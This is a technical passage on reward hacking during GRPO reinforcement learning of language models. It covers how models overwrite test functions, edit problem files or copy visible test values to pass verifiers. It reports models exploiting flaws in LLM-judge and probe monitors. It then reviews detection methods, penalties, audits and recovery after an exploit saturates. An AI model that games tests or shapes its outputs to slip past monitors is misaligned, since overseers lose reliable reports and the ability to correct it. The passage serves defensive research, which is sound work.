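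*ExTra* rewards novelty rather than correctness. It gives accepted rollouts a bonus for differing from earlier responses to the same prompt. The bonus is added after GRPO's normalization, so it works even in groups where every rollout passes. On mathematics problems, this bonus alone raised Qwen3-1.7B's average accuracy by 4 points over GRPO. In a group of seven similar hacks and one real solution, the real solution would probably get the largest bonus. However, a new kind of hack would also get a bonus, and the bonus for real solutions would shrink as similar ones accumulated.

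In runs with known exploits, Wu and Tang score each rollout's internal activations for signs of hacking and lower the advantages of rollouts with above-average scores. This breaks the tie between a hack and a real solution when both pass. They don't raise the advantages of low-scoring rollouts, because that would reward the model for hiding the signs.

Khalifa and colleagues subtract a fixed penalty from the reward of each detected hack, which brought hacking below 20 percent in their runs while preserving legitimate performance. The penalty helps only when some rollouts in the group don't receive it. If the detector catches all eight rollouts in a group, they all lose the same amount, so their rewards stay equal and GRPO still gives no reward update.

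*Audit Where Hacks Pay* (2026) tested the use of information from a stronger verifier after hacking had emerged, in two environments with models of 3 and 4 billion parameters. Checking a small share of the rollouts was enough to suppress hacking, provided that training actively discouraged caught hacks instead of only setting their rewards to zero. This is probably because, in a group with one hack and seven failures, setting the hack's reward to zero makes all eight rewards equal, while a reward below that of the failures gives the hack a negative advantage.

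The recipe that worked in both environments checks the groups with the fewest passes first, because an undetected hack gains the most there. A group whose eight rollouts all pass by hacking is checked last. The method therefore works mainly by stopping the exploit where it is still spreading. The runs lasted only 40 steps, too few to show whether hacking would return.

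## How a saturated exploit can be detected and unlearned

When every rollout passes by hacking, the reward stays high, the model stops changing and no error appears. The exploit is fairly easy to notice once someone inspects the rollouts. It is harder to reverse, because GRPO produces no update from a group of eight hacks, whether all eight are rewarded or all eight are penalized.

### What to log

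When an exploit saturates, the reward levels off near the maximum and the gradient shrinks, but both also happen when a model learns to solve its problems. With one update per batch, the loss doesn't reveal saturation either. The ratio ρ is then 1, so each rollout's term in the GRPO objective equals its advantage, and the advantages in a group sum to zero. Apart from any KL penalty, the reported loss is therefore zero throughout training, whether the rewards in a group differ or are all the same.

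| Quantity to log | Sign of a saturated exploit | Why it isn't conclusive |
|---|---|---|
| share of all-pass groups | rises towards 100% | so does honest mastery |
| share of all-fail groups | falls even on the hardest prompts | a better model also fails less |
| pass rate minus the starting model's solve rate, per prompt | jumps on prompts the model could not solve | real learning sometimes does this |
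| response length | changes suddenly | honest training also changes length |
| independent check on a sample of accepted rollouts | many accepted rollouts fail it | the check may be wrong |

The shares of all-pass and all-fail groups need to be plotted separately, because their sum can stay flat while groups move from one kind to the other.

Comparing the pass rate with the starting model's solve rate is useful because hacks are usually rare before training, so even a flawed verifier measures the starting model's honest ability fairly well. In Wu and Tang's experiments, a pass rate near 100 percent on problems that Phi-4-mini-instruct could rarely solve honestly should have prompted someone to read the code.

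Response length can give an early warning of some exploits. *STAR-GRPO* (Tian, Li et al., 2026) trained Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct against a reward model with a different vocabulary and passed it the policy's token IDs without converting them, so the reward model scored different text from what the policy had written. Under GRPO, the average score rose from −1.9 to 9.6, and responses reached the 2,048-token limit by step 235. Length may not reveal other exploits. An overwritten test function can be short, and the earlier comparison of a hacking model with an honest one found similar changes in length.

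An independent check needs few samples. If 80 percent of accepted rollouts are hacks, a random sample of three will include at least one hack 99 percent of the time. If only 3 percent are hacks, it takes a sample of about 100 to have a 95 percent chance of including one. Khalifa and colleagues note that a simple comparison of files is enough to detect hacks in Countdown-Code, because every hack there edits either the test or the problem definition.

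Few exploits leave such a clear trace, so many teams use a language model as the judge. The judge has to evaluate the policy's output, which changes during training. In the LeetCode experiment where Qwen3-4B could overwrite `run_tests()`, the Claude Haiku 4.5 judge identified hacks with 67 percent accuracy on data collected beforehand but about 50 percent during training. *RH-Detect* (2026), a benchmark of hack detectors, gives another reason not to rely on one detector. Fine-tuning improved a detector's average performance but made it worse on a held-out collection called School of Reward Hacks.

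The model's internal activations may reveal hacking regardless of how the output is worded. Wu and Tang wrote 80 pairs of sentences, none about code, that contrast taking a shortcut with doing the job properly. They used the average difference in activations between the two kinds of sentence as a "shortcut" direction. Scores along this direction separated hacks from other rollouts with an AUC of 0.97, where 0.5 is chance, while directions for verbosity, formality and code style reached 0.51 to 0.57. The average score also rose as hacking spread, so comparing it with earlier training steps could reveal hacking even when all rollouts in a group look alike.

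Checks matter most before the hack dominates. *SimHack*, by Deng and colleagues, tries to predict when that will happen by fitting a simulator to some training recipes and testing it on others. It predicts a typical onset and also an early one, before which only a fifth of runs should begin hacking. A trainer could use the early estimate to decide when to start auditing and how often to save checkpoints.

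### Reviewing whole groups of rollouts

Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes how the company looked for hacks while training an open-weight model with 501 billion parameters on more than 100 million rollouts. For software tasks, a judge model examined each passing submission together with the verifier, and submissions it classified as hacks earned zero reward. Other judges reviewed groups of rollouts to determine why a whole group had failed, whether passing solutions exploited gaps in the tests, and why similar patches had received different grades.

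Comparing the rollouts in a group can reveal an exploit that is easy to miss in a single rollout. A program that special-cases an input may look like a clumsy solution on its own, but the same special case in eight programs suggests that the test has a gap. Reviewing similar patches that received different grades would not help at saturation, because every copy of the hack gets the same grade.

Reflection also checked whether tasks were too easy or too hard for the wrong reasons. For example, a question can look easy because it leaks its own answer. When new hacks appeared during a run, the team removed the affected tasks. This stops those tasks from reinforcing the exploit, but it does not train the model to stop using it.

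### Penalties need something to compare with

The effect of a penalty under GRPO depends on how the hack's penalized reward compares with the rewards of the other rollouts. The table gives the calculated advantage of each hack in a group with seven detected hacks and one other rollout. A correct solution earns 1 and a failed honest attempt earns 0.

| Reward for a detected hack | The other rollout is a failed honest attempt | The other rollout is correct |
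|---|---|---|
| 1 (no penalty) | +0.38 | 0 |
| 0.5 | +0.38 | −0.38 |
| 0 | 0 | −0.38 |
| −0.5 | −0.38 | −0.38 |

When a group contains only hacks and failures, halving the reward for a hack doesn't change its advantage, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the reduction. Only a penalty that puts the hack's reward below that of a failure makes honest attempts more likely even when they fail. If all eight rollouts in a group were detected hacks, every row of the table would give an advantage of zero.

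Recovery therefore depends on how often the policy still produces rollouts that don't use the exploit. If each rollout has a 1 percent chance of being a correct solution that escapes the penalty, 1 − 0.99⁸, or 7.7 percent, of groups of eight contain at least one. At 0.1 percent, only 0.8 percent do. A stronger penalty, which scores hacks below failed honest attempts, helps because the policy can then learn from those failures too. Suppose that 5 percent of rollouts are honest attempts and one in five of those succeeds. If hacks and failures both earn zero, only the 7.7 percent of groups with a correct solution train the policy away from the hack. With the stronger penalty, about 34 percent do.

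Khalifa and colleagues tried penalties of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, and the larger ones worked better. After these penalties, a hack still earned a reward of 0.75, 0.5 or 0.25 respectively, so honest attempts earned more on average only if their success rate was higher than that. The penalty also reduced hacking on tasks outside the training set. On HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, the share of passing solutions that a monitor judged to be hacks fell from 38 to 15 percent.

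In the experiment where Qwen3-4B could overwrite `run_tests()`, the researchers compared penalizing flagged rollouts with screening, which leaves them out of the update. The penalty equaled the reward for passing, so a detected hack earned about as much as a failure. Each setting had three 200-step runs, all starting from the original model. With a monitor that used the true labels, the hacking rate was about 0 percent with the penalty and 0.9 percent with screening. Both methods also produced models that solved more problems than a model trained without the loophole, and the researchers could not fully explain why.

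Hacking gradually increased under screening because screening removed the hacks without discouraging similar behavior. Some correct solutions also overwrote the test function and kept earning reward. At saturation, screening would discard all eight rollouts. If one failed honest attempt remained, it would have no other rollout to be compared with, so its advantage would be zero.

Monitor errors worsened the results of both methods. With 90 percent of the labels correct, the penalty left an average hack rate of 15 percent, because one of the three runs learned to hack. Penalties based on less accurate labels also reduced coding ability more than screening did, probably because they punished parts of honest solutions. But a penalty's success didn't depend on accuracy alone. A probe on the model's activations was only 80 percent accurate during training, yet the penalty based on it brought hacking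 to 0 percent. Perhaps the probe responded to early steps towards a hack, which would make some of its apparent errors useful.

A monitor's errors become more dangerous as the exploit saturates. If a monitor misses one hack in ten, at least one hack goes undetected in 57 percent of all-hack groups of eight, and GRPO rewards it. When correct solutions have fallen to 0.1 percent of rollouts, most of the remaining signal comes from these misses. The effects of random misses roughly cancel, but if the misses depend on how the model writes the hack, training teaches it to write hacks that the monitor overlooks. In the Qwen3-4B experiments, there were some examples of the model exploiting flaws in the monitors.

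### Scores that rank hacks against hacks

Wu and Tang's Advantage Modification uses the shortcut score to change the reward before GRPO normalizes it. For each rollout, it calculates z, the number of standard deviations by which the score differs from the group's average. Rollouts with a negative z keep their reward. In the version that worked best, the others get

new reward = reward × (1 − 2 / (1 + e^(−z)))

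The fraction is 1 at z = 0 and approaches 2 as z grows, so a rollout just above the average loses its whole reward and one far above it gets a negative reward. According to the paper, the score comes from the last token of the prompt, which would make the score identical for all rollouts in a group. The published scores differ between rollouts, so the implementation presumably used the response as well.

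Wu and Tang applied the method from the start of training. They measured hacking when the model had write access to the tests, and problem solving when it didn't.

| Training | Phi-4-mini: hacks | Phi-4-mini: problems solved | Llama-3.2-3B: hacks | Llama-3.2-3B: problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no intervention | 99.9% | 1.2% | 78.9% | 1.9% |
| removing the shortcut direction while generating | 72.3% | 6.1% | 53.4% | 3.0% |
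| penalty from a judge model | 31.6% | 8.1% | 23.6% | 4.3% |
| Advantage Modification | 24.9% | 12.0% | 15.1% | 5.1% |
| no loophole | 2.5% | 15.2% | 1.9% | 6.8% |

The method also reduced hacking from 79.0 to 18.1 percent in Qwen3-4B and from 75.2 to 16.0 percent in Qwen3-8B. These reductions are large, but a model that still hacks in 15 to 25 percent of its responses has not unlearned the exploit, and 200 steps may be too few to show where the hacking rate would settle.

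If all eight rollouts hack, z only measures how each one's score compares with the others. Suppose four score slightly above the average and four slightly below. The upper four lose their reward and the lower four keep it, so GRPO assigns advantages of about −1 and +1. The update is large, but it favors hacks that look less like shortcuts. A lower limit on the standard deviation doesn't prevent this. It keeps z small when the scores are nearly equal, but any positive z still reduces the reward to zero. Comparing each score with a fixed threshold would penalize all eight hacks, and their rewards would be equal again.

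STAR-GRPO handles such a group more cautiously. It scores each rollout in two ways and gives less weight to those whose training score is much higher than the second score. In one experiment, Qwen3-4B answered medical questions. One judge checked the answers against a list of criteria to produce the training reward, and another rated them without the list. With that experiment's settings, an answer that scored 0.9 with the criteria and 0.5 without them would get a weight of about 0.01.

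When too little weight remains in a group, the method sets all of the group's reward advantages to zero, which Tian and colleagues call abstention. This prevents doubtful rewards from reinforcing anything, but it also means that eight obvious hacks produce no update. Abstention had some success as prevention. A third judge, not used in training, gave the resulting model an average score of 0.317, compared with 0.271 for ordinary GRPO, even though the model's training score was slightly lower.

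### After the loophole is closed

Fixing the verifier so that it rejects the hack turns the saturated group's eight passes into eight failures, so GRPO still gives every rollout an advantage of zero. Only an honest success can break the tie, so the 7.7 and 0.8 percent chances calculated for penalties apply here too.

The one-parameter policy shows how long recovery could take. Let f be the share of honest attempts and s the fraction of them that succeed. Near saturation, about 8sf of the groups of eight contain one success, and each such group raises the log-odds of an honest attempt by 0.33. The average gain is 2.65sf per update. With a learning rate of 1, the calculated times are:

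| Rise in the share of honest attempts | All honest attempts succeed | One in five succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| from 0.01% to 0.1% | about 3,400 updates | about 17,000 updates |
| from 0.1% to 1% | about 340 updates | about 1,700 updates |

The first column mirrors the earlier calculation of how fast the last failures disappeared. In this model, a policy takes as long to leave saturation as it took to reach it, and longer if the honest task is hard. Dynamic sampling sped up the disappearance of honest attempts before the repair, but it would now speed up their return, because every group with mixed rewards would contain an honest success.

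A baseline from outside the current group does produce a negative signal after the repair. The next table uses eight identical hacks as an example.

| Baseline | Advantage while the verifier accepts the hack | Advantage just after the repair | Advantage later |
|---|---|---|---|
| group mean (GRPO, Dr. GRPO) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| fixed (the Sign advantage) | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| running average of past rewards | 0 | −1 | fades to 0 |

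The running average settles at 1 during saturation, so a sudden reward of zero produces a negative advantage. If each update replaces a tenth of the average, the advantages are −1, −0.9, −0.81 and so on, shrinking toward zero as the average adapts to constant failure. A value model trained to predict the reward would behave similarly. With the fixed baseline, the advantage stays negative for as long as the rollouts fail.

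This negative signal is weak because penalizing a near-certain choice changes the policy little per update. At an honest share of 0.1 percent, a group of eight hacks with advantages of −1 lowers the log-odds of hacking by 0.001. A group that contains a failed honest attempt raises those log-odds, because that attempt also gets −1. If honest attempts never succeed, the two effects cancel on average. If they sometimes succeed, the Sign advantage lowers the log-odds of hacking by about 2sf per update, slightly less than GRPO's 2.65sf. A fixed baseline makes updates more frequent, but the policy still has to find correct answers.

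Training may also move to another exploit. In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) built 72 simulated institutions with loopholes in their rules. They based 32 of these on real regulations that authorities later amended. Qwen3-30B-A3B proposed strategies and was trained with Dr. GRPO on their simulated results. After each round, the system wrote a rule against every successful exploit and added it to the prompt. Strategies that broke the new rules earned zero reward.

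The model kept finding loopholes, and they became subtler. This fits the earlier experiments with flawed judges, in which each time the reward began to reject one pattern, another took hold. In the historical cases, the model's strategies matched 61 percent of the amendments that real authorities had made.

The setup avoids unanimous groups in two ways. The prompt tells the model which exploits no longer work, so it can switch strategies without first finding an alternative by chance. The reward also ranks the permitted strategies by their results, so they rarely tie. Patching a pass/fail verifier without mentioning the patch in the prompt would provide neither advantage, so the experiment gives little evidence about how quickly a saturated policy would stop using a patched exploit. It is still good evidence that patching alone doesn't lead back to the intended behavior.

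### Repairs that don't work

A repair can also fail without anyone noticing. Rajan revised the audit of coding tasks described earlier to check each exploit by running it alongside the official fix. This lowered the measured share of exploitable SWE-bench Verified tasks to 22.4 percent with the original attacking model, but a stronger model found exploits in 57.8 percent.

The audit also had a language model write new tests to block the exploits. Of the 105 tests that gave a clear result, 65 rejected the official fix. Three of the four runs discarded such tests before a judge model decided whether each remaining test blocked its exploit, and the fourth run skipped this filter. The audit could check 61 of the judge's positive verdicts by running the tests, and 30 of those were wrong. In the run without the filter, the judge reported seven of eight exploitable tasks as repaired, but only one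 was.

The 30 wrong verdicts fall into two groups, with different consequences for a saturated policy:

| What was wrong with the test | Verdicts | Effect on a group of eight hacks |
|---|---|---|
| it accepted both the exploit and the official fix | 16 | all eight still pass, and the exploit remains |
| it rejected the official fix | 14 | correct solutions may fail too, so nothing can break the tie |

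In the second case, more training won't help if the test rejects every correct solution. A trainer might still conclude that the model just needs more time, because the logs would show that the hack no longer earns any reward.

Tests that accept wrong fixes can be repaired if someone runs each proposed test on both the reference solution and the wrong fix. Rajan found 324 wrong fixes that had passed their tests among the training examples for an open coding agent. For 290 of them, the audit produced a test that the reference solution passes and the wrong fix fails. The failure rate of the first repairs is uncertain because the sample had only eight tasks, but the advice to run a test before trusting a judge's opinion of it seems sound.

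### Correcting the policy with audits

More rewards from the same verifier can't show which accepted answers are correct, so projected audit correction, the method of Moya and colleagues, uses an outside check to label a random share of those answers.

From these labels, the method estimates h, the direction in which the weights would have to move to make hacks more likely, and steps the other way. Since that step could also make correct answers less likely, it first removes the part of h that lies along g, the gradient of the acceptance rate:

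correction = −(h − (g · h / ‖g‖²) g)

The correction then leaves the acceptance rate roughly unchanged. If the number of accepted responses stays the same and fewer of them are hacks, more of them must be correct.

Moya and colleagues tested it on the digit-replacement task, where ordinary GRPO had reduced correct answers from 30.5 to 2.2 percent. From the same starting model, the corrected runs did far better:

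| Share of accepted responses audited | Correct answers with projection | Correct answers without projection |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 97.2% | 98.4% |
| 50% | 93.9% | 97.2% |
| 25% | 95.2% | 96.1% |

Auditing a quarter of the accepted responses took about 72 labels per run. The results are strong for so few labels, but the task has an exact answer, whereas an auditor of real software would make mistakes. After five rounds with full auditing, 85.0 percent of answers were correct with the projection and 65.6 percent without it, but the projection did not improve the final accuracy.

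The correction can still update the policy when every GRPO advantage is zero, because the method gives it a minimum step size. If seven hacks and one correct solution all pass, GRPO learns nothing from the group, but the audit gives the correct solution a weight of +1 and each hack about −0.14. If all eight are hacks and the auditor labels them all, the weights are zero again, since this method also compares each response with the others in its group. If the auditor labels only some of them, the method would make the labeled hacks less likely and the unlabeled ones more likely, and these effects average to zero.

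At the end of the uncorrected run, 97.8 percent of accepted answers were hacks. If training started from that point, about 30 percent of rounds would still include a correct answer in one of their two groups. Recovery therefore looks feasible, but the published runs all start much earlier.

### Starting points in the published experiments

Most of the evidence for these interventions concerns prevention:

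| Experiment | Hacks at the start | Hacks afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, penalty with true labels | 0.09% | about 0% |
| Khalifa and colleagues: penalties, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | near 0% | below 20% |
| Wu and Tang: Advantage Modification, Phi-4-mini-instruct | attempts common, few successful | 24.9% |
| Moya and colleagues: audit correction, Qwen2-0.5B | 39.1% | 1.7% |

*Audit Where Hacks Pay*, discussed earlier, intervened after hacking had emerged, but for only 40 steps. No published experiment appears to start with a model that hacks in nearly every rollout, repair the verifier and measure how long the model takes to return to honest work.

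Inoculation prompting is unlikely to fill that gap. It adds an instruction to the training prompts saying that exploiting the loophole is wanted, then removes the instruction at test time. The aim is for the model to learn to hack only when asked. In Countdown-Code, Khalifa and colleagues found that this nearly eliminated hacking without the instruction. It also impaired real problem solving early in training, and performance only partly recovered. With Qwen3-4B and the overwritable test function, inoculation prompting gave modest protection that varied a lot between runs.

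The method depends on the model learning to hack while it sees the instruction, but a saturated model has already learned to hack without it. Adding the instruction then produces more groups of eight passing hacks. These groups give no gradient from the reward, so the model can't learn to connect hacking with the instruction.

### Demonstrations and earlier checkpoints

Supervised fine-tuning on honest solutions doesn't have this problem, because the trainer supplies the text and gives it an advantage of one, even if the policy would almost never write it. In the one-parameter policy, each update on an honest demonstration raises the log-odds of an honest attempt by 1 − f, which is largest when honest attempts are rarest. At a learning rate of 1, raising the share of honest attempts from 0.1 to 50 percent takes about eight updates. After a repair, GRPO takes 340 updates to get from 0.1 to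 1 percent, even if every honest attempt succeeds. A language model won't follow these numbers, but the difference is a good reason to try demonstrations before waiting for GRPO to find a correct answer.

The verifier still needs repairing, since GRPO would otherwise reinforce the exploit again. The demonstrations also have to be clean. When Khalifa and colleagues removed the hacks, which made up 1.2 percent of their fine-tuning data, and repeated the reinforcement learning, hacking stayed near zero and the model solved about 78 percent of the problems, the best result of all their interventions. They had removed the hacks before the model learned to exploit the loophole, so the result supports careful filtering but doesn't show that clean examples can undo an exploit.

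A model that behaves honestly on the repaired task may still hack on other tasks. After training on Countdown-Code, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct hacked on HumanEval in 38 percent of the solutions that passed the visible tests, up from 3 percent before any of this training. There it copied values from the visible tests instead of rewriting a test file. A trainer who fixes one verifier should also check other tasks for other kinds of hack.

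Going back to an earlier checkpoint avoids the need for unlearning but loses any legitimate progress made since. The checkpoint should come from before the exploit began to spread, not just before it saturated. Wu and Tang's models began to hack successfully around step 25 of 200, so a model saved at step 100 would already have learned the exploit. The fine-tuned models in Countdown-Code showed that a low hack rate doesn't guarantee a clean checkpoint. If the fine-tuning examples used before reinforcement learning contained hacks, the trainer may have to return to the model from before fine-tuning and filter the data before fine-tuning again.
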